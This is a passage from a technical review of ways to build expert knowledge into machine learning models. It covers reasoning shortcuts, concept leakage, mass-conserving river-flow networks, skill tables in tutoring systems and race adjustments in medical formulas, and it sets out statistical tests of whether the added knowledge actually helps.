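With semantic loss, the penalty for breaking logical rules, the network stopped classifying upside-down sixes as nines. It never broke the rule on these images, but it did not learn to recognize a single six, and its overall accuracy fell by 12 points. Checking only for violations would miss this failure. Developers should also count how often the rule's condition holds, because a condition that hardly ever holds is a warning sign.

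The matrix method and DeepStochLog, which builds its rules into a probabilistic grammar, both learned the missing digit. But on USPS, another handwritten-digit dataset, DeepStochLog recognized only 56.6% of sixes and the matrix method only 42.4%, so neither reliably fixes the problem.

### What the remedies cost

The driving example shows how much each remedy can achieve. The counts below assume that all four situations occur in the training data.

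| Remedy | Readings left | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | – |
| Each situation must have a different reading | 6 | No expert time, but a harder training task |
| Train on the ambulance rule as well | 4 | The correct ambulance action for each image |
| Label pedestrians in every image | 4 | One judgement per image |
| Label both concepts in every image | 1 | Two judgements per image |
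| Use separate networks for the light and the road | 1 | The position of each in the image |

Marconato and colleagues describe several methods for the second row, such as requiring another network to reconstruct the image from the concepts. This prevents the model from merging two situations but not from swapping them. The method in the last row works because a network that receives only the image of the road cannot respond to the light. However, developers rarely have the positions, and programs that estimate them make mistakes. The method also depends on which situations the training data covers. If pedestrians appeared only at red lights, the road network could ignore them without causing a wrong action in training.

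Labelling concepts is the most direct remedy, but a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still misidentify the concepts in other combinations. In the worst case, experts would have to label every combination, which is about two million for 21 yes-or-no concepts.

Training on several tasks at once helps only if the tasks together distinguish the concepts. Marconato and colleagues consider a network that learns from two pairs of digits, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. If the tasks are to predict the sum and which digit is larger, the network can still misread the digits, for example by taking the first pair as 3 and 6. Predicting the sum and the product doesn't guarantee the intended reading either, although Marconato and colleagues state that it does. Swapping the digits within a pair changes neither result, so the network could still read every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as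 a 4. Adding the comparison as a third task would rule this out.

### One labelled example per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, reduce the number of labels by using prototypes. An expert labels one or a few examples of each concept. The network converts each example into a list of numbers, z, and averages the lists for a concept c to obtain its prototype, z_c. It then classifies a new image by its distance from the prototypes:

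p(c) = exp(−‖z − z_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − z_k‖²)

where the sum covers all the competing concepts k. Training still penalizes wrong final answers, but an image that resembles the labelled 4 is now hard to read as anything else.

The researchers tested this on MNIST-EvenOdd, another addition task in which only some pairs of digits occur. The table gives the F1 score for digit recognition, averaged over the ten digits, for three ways of applying the rules.

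| Remedy | Labels from experts | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruct the images | None | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Encourage varied readings | None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Label some concepts | Every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Varied readings and labels | Every 4 and 9 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Prototypes | Ten images | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

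Ten labelled images did as well as the best combination of other remedies, and they worked with all three methods. The gain came partly from the labels themselves. DeepProbLog recognized 8% of digits without help, 64% when the researchers first trained its network on altered copies of the same ten images, and 97% with prototypes. On a task with coloured shapes, this initial training alone gave an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.94 for prototypes.

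Concept labels lose much of their benefit if the expert skips a concept. In the shapes task, DeepProbLog's F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example and to 0.42 when two had none.

Real driving images were much harder. The researchers labelled 126 of them for 21 concepts, which took 2,646 yes-or-no judgements, but F1 rose only from 0.08 to 0.16. The reported spreads of these scores, 0.13 and 0.15, are larger than the gain. Prototypes work when examples of a concept look alike, as handwritten fours do, but a reason for stopping can look very different from one street to the next.

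### Finding the doubtful concepts

When experts cannot label every concept, the model can still indicate which ones are unreliable. A method called BEARS trains several networks to give the right final answers while differing as much as possible in the concepts they predict. In the driving example, one network may classify a pedestrian as a red light while another classifies the pedestrian correctly, which suggests that the concept is unreliable. If all the networks classify green lights the same way, the rule and data probably determine that concept.

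Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten networks are enough, so the method takes extra computing time rather than expert time. It does not remove shortcuts, but experts can first label the concepts the networks disagree on, which corrects the model with fewer labels than choosing examples by an ordinary model's uncertainty. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

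A single network usually cannot represent this uncertainty. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.5 each to "red light" and "pedestrian" because either could be the one present. Most systems treat the concepts as independent, so the probability that neither is present, and that the car therefore goes, is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Training penalizes this chance of going, which pushes the network towards certainty about one interpretation, whether or not it is correct.

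Developers can also look for shortcuts before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) use a logic solver to search for every reading that satisfies the rules. If it finds an unintended one, their program fixes the meaning of one network output and searches again. In one example, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, each used once. The rules require the first and last digits to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. Eight readings satisfy these rules. Fixing one output leaves two readings, and fixing another leaves only the intended one.

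The search took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmarks. MNIST-Half had two shortcuts, and requiring each digit to have a different reading removed both. On the addition benchmarks, experts would need to fix only one or two outputs. On the driving images, the program had to fix all 21, so the rules it used did almost nothing to constrain the concepts. These rules came from only a few artificial examples, and a fuller set might constrain them more. The program also failed to repair a second driving benchmark with 21 outputs. Fixing all 21 should always leave only one reading, so the failure may lie in the software.

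### When a banned feature returns through others

Reasoning shortcuts involve concepts that appear in the rules. A model can also keep a bias after an expert removes the feature that carries it, as Caruana and colleagues warned about asthma in the pneumonia data.

Suppose 70% of the pupils in each of two equally large schools can answer a question. Only school A teaches pupils to write "1/2", which the faulty key rejects, so 50% of its pupils are marked correct, compared with 70% in school B. An expert therefore tells the developer to remove the school from the model's inputs. But 90% of pupils in school A use tablets, compared with 10% in school B. The share marked correct is therefore 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 70% = 52% among tablet users and 68% among the others. A model whose only input is the device will predict these figures. Its average prediction is 53.6% for school A and 66.4% for school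 B, so 12.8 points of the 20-point bias remain.

Several weak substitutes together can restore more of the bias than one alone. With three such features, each matching the school 90% of the time and otherwise unrelated, about 18 of the 20 points return. Banning the tablet as well would still leave the other two features.

To detect this, a developer can train a separate model to predict the banned feature from the remaining inputs. If it succeeds, the main model can still reproduce the bias through those inputs. Here, the separate model would be right for 90% of pupils using the device alone. The developer can then check whether the main model is biased by comparing its average predictions for the two schools, provided that other evidence, such as hand-marked scripts, indicates that the schools are equally good.

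Keeping the school in the model during training can work better than removing it. The school, rather than the device, then accounts for the whole difference. When making predictions, the developer enters "school B" for every pupil, and the model predicts 70% for all of them. This requires the expert to know which school's marks are right, and it would also erase any real difference between the schools.

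### Extra information in concept scores

Even correct labels for every concept may not stop a bias from passing through. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have labelled, such as the width of the joint space in a knee X-ray, and then predicts the diagnosis from the concept scores alone. The usual training objective adds the two errors together:

diagnosis loss + λ × concept loss

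The diagnosis loss rewards any useful information in the scores, whether or not it belongs to the concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) calls the result concept leakage.

Suppose a model first scores whether a pupil understands fractions, then uses that score to predict the recorded mark. Among pupils who understand fractions, it gives 0.9 to those who write "0.5" and 0.8 to those who write "1/2". Both scores count as "yes", so the model appears to judge understanding accurately. But the second stage can learn to predict a lost mark from a score of 0.8, which reproduces the answer key's error of marking "1/2" wrong.

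One common cause is that the experts' list of concepts is too short to predict the outcome, so training encodes the missing information in the scores for the listed concepts. Some developers therefore add unlabelled concepts or a separate channel for the remaining information. This can reduce the extra information in the listed concepts' scores, but the final prediction then depends partly on something no expert has defined.

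Rounding each score to yes or no removes the difference between 0.8 and 0.9. Sinha and Zhang write that fixed yes-or-no values leak more than graded scores, but they seem to have swapped the two, because a graded score can carry much more information. A yes-or-no value can still leak if the model gets the concept wrong for some pupils, but those errors show up as lower concept accuracy.

Rounding is also a useful test. If the final predictions become much less accurate when the scores are rounded or replaced with an expert's correct concept values, the second stage was probably using information other than the concepts. Another test is to cover the part of an image that shows the concept. Sinha and Zhang describe a 2024 study by Raman and colleagues in which concept bottleneck models still gave values for concepts whose evidence was completely hidden.

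### When the flexible part cancels the expert part

Hybrid models combine an expert's formula with a neural network that learns what the formula misses. If the network is flexible enough, it can also learn to undo the formula. For example, the spare units in the AutoThinking network let cheese affect the final score without going through the experts' rules.

Responsible-DKT adds the outputs of its teaching rules to the output of a recurrent network. Suppose a developer fixes the weight of the "not mastered" rule at −1 so that training cannot weaken it. The recurrent network receives the same answers as the rule, so it can learn to cancel the rule by adding 1 whenever it applies. A total that would have been 0.4 without the rule is then still 0.4, and the predicted chance of success is still 60%. A teacher who inspected the model would still see a weight of −1 on the rule.

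Switching the rule off after training would be misleading here. The network would still add 1, so the total would rise to 1.4 and the prediction to 80%, which would suggest that the rule had been lowering the prediction. Retraining the model without the rule would give 60% again, showing that the rule had not changed the prediction.

The same problem can arise in hydrology. A simple formula treats a river basin as a bucket whose daily outflow equals k times the water stored. In a hybrid model, a neural network can set k each day from the weather. If the basin holds 100 mm of water and 5 mm flows out that day, k should be 0.05. If the formula leaves out snowmelt and therefore estimates only 50 mm of storage, the network can set k to 0.10 and still predict 5 mm. The river forecast is then correct even though the estimate of stored water is half the true value.

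Accurate outflow forecasts are therefore poor evidence that the formula is helping. Swings in k that a hydrologist cannot explain suggest that it is not, as do storage estimates that disagree with measurements of soil moisture or snow that the model never received. A developer can also retrain the model with a deliberately wrong formula. If the forecasts stay equally good, their accuracy comes from the network rather than the formula.

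To limit the cancellation, a developer can penalize the size of the network's contribution. Suppose an expert's formula predicts that 70% of pupils will answer correctly, the faulty records show 50%, and the network adds a correction n. Training minimizes

(50 − 70 − n)² + λn²

and the best correction is n = −20/(1 + λ). With λ = 0, the network cancels the expert's knowledge completely and the model predicts 50%. With λ = 1 it predicts 60%, and with λ = 9 it predicts 68%. If the penalty applies to every pupil's prediction, it does not lose influence as the records grow, unlike the teacher's prior. As in expert-augmented machine learning, however, a developer who tuned λ on the faulty records would choose zero.

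## When the expert knowledge is wrong or clashes with faulty measurements

A developer can stop a network from cancelling an expert's formula by making the formula a hard constraint, but the formula may then conflict with the measurements. Hydrologists have tested this with the law of conservation of mass, which requires that water entering a river basin either leave it or stay there. The records may violate this law even though the real basin does not, because rain and river gauge readings contain errors.

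### A network that cannot create water

The usual neural network for river forecasts is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network whose memory cells can hold information for months. The cells contain numbers without physical units, so an LSTM can predict more water than has fallen. Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, turned the cells into water stores. Each day, the network divides the recorded rain among the cells in shares that add up to 1. It then moves water between cells without changing the total, releases a share of each cell's contents and subtracts what it has released. As a result,

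water stored today = water stored yesterday + recorded rain − water released

Temperature, sunshine and other inputs can change the shares, but they cannot add water.

Some rain evaporates or sinks deep into the ground and never reaches the river gauge. The network therefore has some cells for this lost water, which are left out of the river forecast. The predicted flow need not equal the recorded rain, but over the years it cannot exceed that rain plus the water stored at the start.

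The effect of a faulty gauge depends on whether it reads too low or too high. Suppose a mountain basin receives 1,000 mm of snow and rain a year, of which 700 mm reaches the river. If wind blows half of the snow and rain past the gauge, the record shows 500 mm, and the network's long-run forecast will be at least 200 mm a year too low. If the gauge instead records 1,200 mm, the network can send the extra 200 mm to the cells for lost water. The river forecast can then be right, although the estimate of lost water is too high.

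### Two rainfall records that disagree

In 2020 the hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that errors like these might explain why LSTMs forecast rivers better than conceptual models, which represent a basin as a few connected stores of water. An LSTM can learn to correct a consistent error in the rainfall record, but a conceptual model always conserves water, so it has to account for all the recorded water.

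Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, using 531 basins in the United States. They used two rainfall records, Daymet and NLDAS, whose long-term totals differ, so at least one must be wrong. With each record, they compared an ordinary LSTM, the mass-conserving LSTM and the Sacramento model, a standard conceptual model. They trained the networks on all basins together and fitted the Sacramento model to each basin separately. The training data ran from October 1999 to September 2008, and the test data covered the ten years before.

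One of their scores, the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), combines three comparisons between predicted and measured flow:

KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²)

Here r is the correlation, α is the ratio of the two standard deviations and β is the ratio of the two averages. A perfect forecast has a KGE of 1. If every prediction were exactly 20% too high, α and β would both be 1.2 and the KGE would be 0.72. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) is also 1 for a perfect forecast, and 0 for a model that always predicts the average flow. Mutual information measures how much the predictions reduce uncertainty about the flow, and a consistent bias hardly affects it.

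The table gives the median KGE and NSE for 530 basins (one had gaps in its records) and the mutual information for all of them combined.

| Rainfall record | Score | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | KGE | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Daymet | NSE | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Daymet | Mutual information | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| NLDAS | KGE | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
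| NLDAS | NSE | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| NLDAS | Mutual information | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Frame and colleagues conclude that enforcing mass conservation generally harms predictions but explains only a small part of the gap between deep learning and conceptual models. They attribute most of the gap to the fixed structure and equations of conceptual models. The constraint does explain little of the gap in NSE. With Daymet, the LSTM scored 0.12 higher than the Sacramento model, and conserving mass lowered the network's score by only 0.01. When performance is measured by mutual information, however, the constraint accounts for about 40% of the gap with either record.

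The evidence of harm is also mixed. With Daymet data, the ordinary LSTM had the higher KGE in 323 basins and the mass-conserving LSTM in 208. With NLDAS data, the mass-conserving LSTM had the higher KGE in 282 basins and the ordinary LSTM in 249.

The Sacramento model predicted far too much water in the eastern states when it used Daymet, which suggests that Daymet overstates the rain there. Yet both networks did slightly better with Daymet than with NLDAS. Daymet apparently contains more information about river flow despite its bias, which the networks learned to correct. The mass-conserving network could do this because it can discard surplus water. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of the constraint when records miss rain, where it should reduce accuracy more.

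### Where conserving water helps

The constraint helped in other comparisons, at least in some conditions. In Hoedt and colleagues' test on 447 basins, the mass-conserving network had a slightly lower median NSE than the LSTM (0.744 compared with 0.763) but predicted high flows better. It underestimated the highest 2% of flows by a median of 14.7%, against 15.7% for the LSTM. The difference is small, but many water managers care more about floods than about average days.

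Li and Zhao (2024), in *Robustness of the long short-term memory network in rainfall-runoff prediction*, found that building in mass conservation helped more when data were sparse. They trained a separate network for each of 531 basins. With three years of training data, the median KGE was 0.580 for the mass-conserving network and 0.493 for the LSTM. With nine years, the figures were 0.660 and 0.649. Monotonic constraints and logical rules also helped most when there were few examples.

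A referee of an earlier version, *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network*, objected that LSTMs need data from many basins to work well, so the constraint may have looked good only because the LSTMs performed poorly. The two networks also differed in size, and only the LSTM used dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training. The result is still relevant to someone with records from a single river, but Frame and colleagues' comparison deserves more weight when hundreds of basins are available for training.

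### Correcting the rain or opening the basin

If the records do not balance, a developer can let the model correct its rainfall input or let unrecorded water enter and leave. Wang and Gupta (2023), in *A Mass-Conserving-Perceptron for Machine-Learning-Based Modeling of Geoscientific Systems*, tried both in a model with a single water store, using 40 years of data from the Leaf River in Mississippi. They scored each year with a rescaled Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE), which is 0 for a model that always predicts the average flow.

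Correcting the input brought little improvement, raising the worst year's score by only about 0.02. The model learned to add water when the recorded rain exceeded about 130 mm in a day, which may mean that the gauges miss some of the heaviest rain. Letting water in and out raised the worst year's score from 0.30 to as much as 0.60 and left the better years almost unchanged. The model added water throughout one dry year, which Wang and Gupta take as support for an underground exchange of water with the surrounding land.

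*A Mass Conservation Relaxed (MCR) LSTM Model for Streamflow Simulation Across CONUS* reports that a similar change helped across 531 basins. A mass-conserving LSTM with a two-way exchange of water was more accurate than the strict version, though still less accurate than an ordinary LSTM. The gains were mainly on the Plains, where the exchange improved the simulation of water loss, and in the West, where it suggested that rivers receive water missing from the rainfall record.

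Such an exchange can also hide a fault in the model. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025) added one to a single-store model of 513 basins, raising the median rescaled KGE from 0.72 to 0.76. But many basins, particularly snowy ones, appeared to gain water most of the time. The model had no way to store snow, so the exchange apparently supplied the missing meltwater. A version with a snow store and no exchange reached 0.78. A hydrologist who had treated the extra water as evidence of faulty gauges would have corrected the data when the fault was in the model.

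### An outlet that suits some basins

Expert knowledge can also be true in some places but not others. In *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling*, Farmani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) added a drain to the bottom of a model's soil store so that water could leave without reaching the river. Water does sink below the soil in real basins. They tested the drain with five versions of the model in 15 basins, three from each of five regions.

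| Region | Average change in rescaled KGE with the drain |
|---|---|
| Arid | +0.16 |
| Snowy | +0.38 |
| Rainy, three regions | −0.05, −0.08 and −0.08 |

Farmani and colleagues explain that the drain removes too much water in rainy basins, leaving too little to keep the river flowing. Training sets how far the drain opens, so in principle it could have almost closed the drain in those basins. The loss of accuracy shows that developers cannot rely on training to switch off an unsuitable component.

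The large gain in snowy basins is harder to interpret. Farmani and colleagues suggest that the drain represents the delayed release of water, but in their equations the drained water never returns to the river. The drain may instead be compensating for the model's lack of a snow store. In one snowy basin, the best version scored only 0.29, compared with 0.69 for an LSTM. Because the study has three basins per region, it is stronger evidence for checking a rule separately in each climate than for any particular rule about drainage.

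### One wrong entry in a skill table

Conservation of mass is true everywhere, but an educator's description of what a question requires may be wrong. Many learner models use a Q-matrix, a table in which an expert marks the skills that each question needs. The psychologist Kikumi Tatsuoka developed the idea in the 1980s. Here is a small example:

| Question | Adding fractions with the same denominator | Finding a common denominator |
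|---|---|---|
| 1/5 + 2/5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 + 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

A 1 means the question needs the skill. Suppose the expert overlooks that the second question needs the second skill and enters 0. A pupil then answers the first question correctly and the second incorrectly.

In this example, each skill starts with a mastery probability of 0.5, independently of the other. A pupil answers correctly with probability 0.9 if they have every skill the question needs, and otherwise guesses correctly with probability 0.2. Each answer updates the estimates as in Bayesian knowledge tracing, but with no allowance for learning. After the first answer, the probability that the pupil can add fractions is 0.82.

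With the correct table, the model can attribute the wrong answer to either skill, but the faulty one leaves only addition or a slip as explanations.

| Mastery estimate | Correct table | Faulty table |
|---|---|---|
| Adding fractions, after one wrong answer | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Common denominator, after one wrong answer | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Adding fractions, after a second wrong answer of the same kind | 0.70 | 0.07 |
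| Common denominator, after a second wrong answer of the same kind | 0.16 | 0.50 |

A tutoring system that used the faulty table would give the pupil more practice in a skill she probably has instead of the one she probably lacks. Further answers make the estimate worse, because the model applies the same wrong entry to each one.

### Revising the table from pupils' answers

Pupils' answers can reveal such an omission. De la Torre (2008), in *An Empirically Based Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the DINA Model*, proposed choosing the skills for each question that best separate pupils who have all of them from pupils who do not. In the example, pupils with both skills answer 1/2 + 1/3 correctly 90% of the time and all others 20% of the time, a gap of 70 percentage points. If the table lists only addition, half of the pupils who appear qualified cannot find a common denominator. The success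 rate of the apparently qualified group is then 55%, and the gap shrinks to 35 points. The method would therefore suggest adding the missing skill. But the analyst has to use the same table to estimate who has which skill, so the method becomes less reliable the more wrong entries the table has.

Koedinger, McLaughlin and Stamper (2012), in *Automated Student Model Improvement*, searched for better skill tables in 11 data sets from tutoring programs and educational games. The search combined and split skills that people had already proposed. In at least ten of the 11 data sets, it found a table that predicted held-out answers better than the original. In a follow-up, Koedinger and colleagues (2013) redesigned part of a geometry tutor around one of these discoveries, and students reached mastery more efficiently. This improvement in learning is stronger evidence than better prediction because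 it shows the revised skills were useful for teaching.

Language models can now draft a skill table from the text of the questions. Moore, Schmucker and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Generation and Tagging of Knowledge Components from Multiple-Choice Questions*, had GPT-4 name the skill each question tests. Its best answers matched the human-assigned skill for 56% of chemistry questions and 35% of questions from a course on e-learning. Where the two differed, subject experts preferred GPT-4's version about two thirds of the time. The human-made table also contains questionable entries, so a low match rate does not mean the machine-made one is worse.

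In *Automated Knowledge Component Generation for Interpretable Knowledge Tracing in Coding Problems*, Duan, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) compared how well the two kinds of table predicted students' later results. On two sets of students' programming exercises, skills generated by a language model predicted better than skills written by people.

A change to the skill table can improve predictions only because it fits a fault in the records. When the answer key rejects "1/2", a search may find that adding a skill called "writing decimals" improves predictions for exactly the questions affected. The prediction score would support adding the skill, although the answer key should be corrected instead.

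### When radiologists miss the source of pain

In these examples, the expert's knowledge and the data contain different errors, so each can help reveal errors in the other. This check doesn't work when experts share the bias of the data. Doctors use X-rays to grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, published in 1957 after research on British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade, which could suggest that the extra pain comes from outside the knee.

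In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict pain from X-rays, using patients' own reports of pain as labels instead of radiologists' grades. They then measured how much of the racial gap in pain remained between patients with the same severity score. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's scores for 43%.

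A network trained to reproduce the grades could not have found this, however many X-rays it was given. Asking radiologists to review its output would not have helped much either, because they would have judged it by the same scale. The researchers also found that the network's advantage depended on a racially and economically diverse training set.

The result does not show that the network found physical damage in every case. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks can often identify a patient's recorded race from an X-ray. Some of the 43% could therefore reflect average differences in reported pain between racial groups. Comparisons among patients of the same race are less affected by this problem. Radiologists could also examine knees that the network scores as severe but they grade as mild, to find out what the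 scale omits.

### A race adjustment in a kidney formula

Doctors estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the studies behind the formula, Black participants had better measured kidney function than others with the same creatinine level, and a common explanation was that they had more muscle on average. Because the data and this explanation agreed, a check for conflicts between them would not have flagged the adjustment. But both used recorded race in place of causes that the formula did not measure.

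The adjustment affected treatment. In the United States, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. With the multiplier, a Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 had an estimate of 20.9 and could not yet start accumulating time.

In 2021 two American kidney organizations recommended a new formula that omits race. The national transplant network barred hospitals from using race-based estimates in 2022, and from January 2023 it required them to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old formula had delayed. The Associated Press reported that more than 14,000 patients had received corrections by March 2024.

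Removing race from the kidney function formula did not eliminate its error. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared formulas with direct measurements of kidney function. The old formula overestimated Black patients' kidney function by a median of 3.7 units, and removing only the race multiplier led to an underestimate of 7.1. The new creatinine formula underestimated Black patients' function by 3.6 and overestimated other patients' by 3.9. Adding a second blood test, for a protein called cystatin C, gave more accurate results and smaller differences between the groups than changing the creatinine formula alone.

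### Looking for a common cause

Before combining expert knowledge with data, a developer should ask whether errors in the two have a common cause. Suppose a teacher misjudges 10% of pupils' answers and 20% of the recorded marks are wrong. The table compares unrelated errors with the worst case, in which whatever misleads the teacher also makes the recorded mark wrong.

| | Unrelated errors | Common cause |
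|---|---|---|
| Teacher and mark disagree | 26% | 10% |
| Both are wrong | 2% | 10% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 2.7% | 11% |

If someone correctly settled every disagreement, 2% of the answers would still be wrong in the first case and 10% in the second. Yet the second case would look more reassuring, because the teacher agrees with the marks more often.

A rain gauge and the law of conservation of mass have no common source of error, so a conflict between them is a good reason to inspect the gauge or look for a process missing from the model. When a radiologist reviews a model trained on radiologists' grades, the review and the grades have a common source of error, so the developer needs other evidence, such as patients' reports. In a school, the teacher who wrote the answer key may also have written the skill table and be checking the model. A colleague who had no part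 in writing the key should then mark a random sample of scripts, including some on which the teacher and the recorded marks agree.

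## Testing whether the injected knowledge made the difference

A model with added expert knowledge may predict better than its predecessor for unrelated reasons, such as having more parameters or because its developers spent longer choosing its settings. A series of tests, starting with the easiest to run, can separate these explanations.

### The same model without the knowledge

The developer removes the knowledge and nothing else, retrains the model and compares the two versions on the same test cases. Both versions need the same inputs and equal tuning. The test of Responsible-DKT without its rules apparently removed the averages as well, so the two versions had different inputs. Random starting weights also affect accuracy, so the developer should train each version several times.

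The test set must be large enough to detect the expected gain. When two models face the same cases, only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong can separate them. McNemar's test, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains, uses just these cases. If the new model alone is right on b cases and the old one alone on c, the test calculates

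(b − c)²/(b + c)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Let p be the share of cases on which only one model is right, and d the gain in accuracy. The number of test cases needed is

n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²))² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* used the same formula to plan a comparison of two screening tests in Nairobi.

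If the two models disagree on 5% of cases and the new one gains 1.2 percentage points, p = 0.05 and d = 0.012. The formula gives (0.438 + 0.188)²/0.000144, or about 2,700 cases. The new model alone would be right on about 84 of these and the old one alone on about 52.

| Gain in accuracy | Models disagree on | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points | 2% | 1,100 |
| 1.2 points | 5% | 2,700 |
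| 1.2 points | 10% | 5,400 |
| 2.4 points | 5% | 680 |
| 2.0 points | 10% | 2,000 |

The last row agrees with a simulation in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), which found nearly 80% power with 2,000 cases and about 25% with 500. The AutoThinking study had a test set of 85 players, so one extra player amounted to 1.2 points. At 5% disagreement, its networks would have differed on about four players. Even if the new network had been right about all four, a split that one-sided happens by chance one time in eight. When disagreements are this rare, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* favours the mid-p version of the test, which has more power than the traditional exact version.

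The formula assumes independent cases. In knowledge tracing, 2,700 answers from 30 pupils contain less information than one answer each from 2,700 pupils, because a model that is wrong about a pupil's ability will probably mispredict many of that pupil's answers.

### The same model with false knowledge

A model may perform better with expert knowledge than without it for reasons unrelated to the content of that knowledge. Any restriction on a model can stop it from fitting chance patterns in the data, an effect called regularization. To test whether the content matters, the developer can replace the knowledge with false knowledge of the same form.

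*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tests whether injected knowledge made the difference in programs that answer questions about pictures. Such programs often guess from the question alone. If most training questions beginning "What sport" have the answer "tennis", a program can do well without using the picture. Two methods, HINT and SCR, were meant to prevent this by training the network to rely on the parts of the picture that people considered relevant. The researchers tested both on data in which the common answers differed between training and test, so that guessing from the question alone would fail. A network trained without either method was right 40.1% of the time.

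| Parts of the picture used as cues | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

Anyone comparing only against a network trained without cues would have attributed a gain of eight or nine points to people's knowledge. False cues produced the same gain. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra training had made the network rely less on answers that were common in the training data. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to about 75%. On a version of the data where the common answers were the same in training and testing, test accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3%. A network trained with a penalty that used no cues, and only pushed the score of every answer towards zero for 1% of the training examples, reached 48.9% on the original test.

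The human cues had some effect on which parts of the picture the networks used. More of the correct answers depended on a relevant region with human cues than with false ones, but even then the share was only 30% for HINT and 20% for SCR.

A failed test may also mean that the model received incomplete or inaccurate knowledge. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) examined a similar data set and found that only 30% of the training questions came with all the visual information needed to answer them. The software that matched people's cues to objects also marked 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 were. Reich and Schultz supplied the missing information in training, corrected the cues and tested on questions with complete information. The best method then raised accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8% on a test where the common answers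 differed from those in training. With the cruder matching it reached 66.4%, so the accuracy of the cues mattered. On a second data set, which had poorer annotations, the corrections did not consistently help.

In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave early language models facts from a database to help with tasks such as finding medical terms. Across 12 data sets, randomly chosen facts helped about as much as facts that matched the text, and so did pure noise in the tests that included it. After the researchers pruned the database, matched facts helped more than random ones, which suggests that the original facts were too complicated for the models to use.

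Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, tested 15 neural networks whose connections follow biological pathways, which are groups of genes that work together. They shuffled the genes' connections but kept the number of connections per unit. Over 20 runs of each network, the shuffled version did significantly better for three networks, and the other 12 showed no significant difference. The researchers had chosen the settings for the real pathways, which should have favoured the unshuffled versions. However, results for some networks varied a lot between runs, so the study could have missed small benefits from the real pathways.

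The shuffled networks also produced plausible explanations. Of the 100 inputs ranked most important in one network, 21 had known links to tumours when the network used the real pathways, and 20 did when it used shuffled ones. An expert who recognized these genes might have taken them as evidence that the pathways had guided the network.

In hydrology, *To bucket or not to bucket?* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) used an LSTM to adjust the parameters of a water-store model every day. The study then tested two replacements for that model, a single store and a deliberately implausible arrangement in which water passed through the slowest store before reaching the soil. The table gives the median NSE for 669 British river basins.

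| Expert structure | Alone | With the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic, several stores | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single store | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Deliberately implausible | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| None | – | 0.87 |

The LSTM compensated for most of the damage. Soil-moisture estimates from the realistic structure had a correlation of 0.86 with an independent data set, but this is weak evidence for the structure because the implausible one scored 0.85. Soil moisture depends heavily on rain and evaporation, which every version received as inputs. Developers should therefore run the false version through every check, including checks of concepts such as soil moisture. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) avoids the problem by using fixed parameters for each basin, so no network can compensate for a bad structure. Its model matched the median accuracy of LSTMs on three continents.

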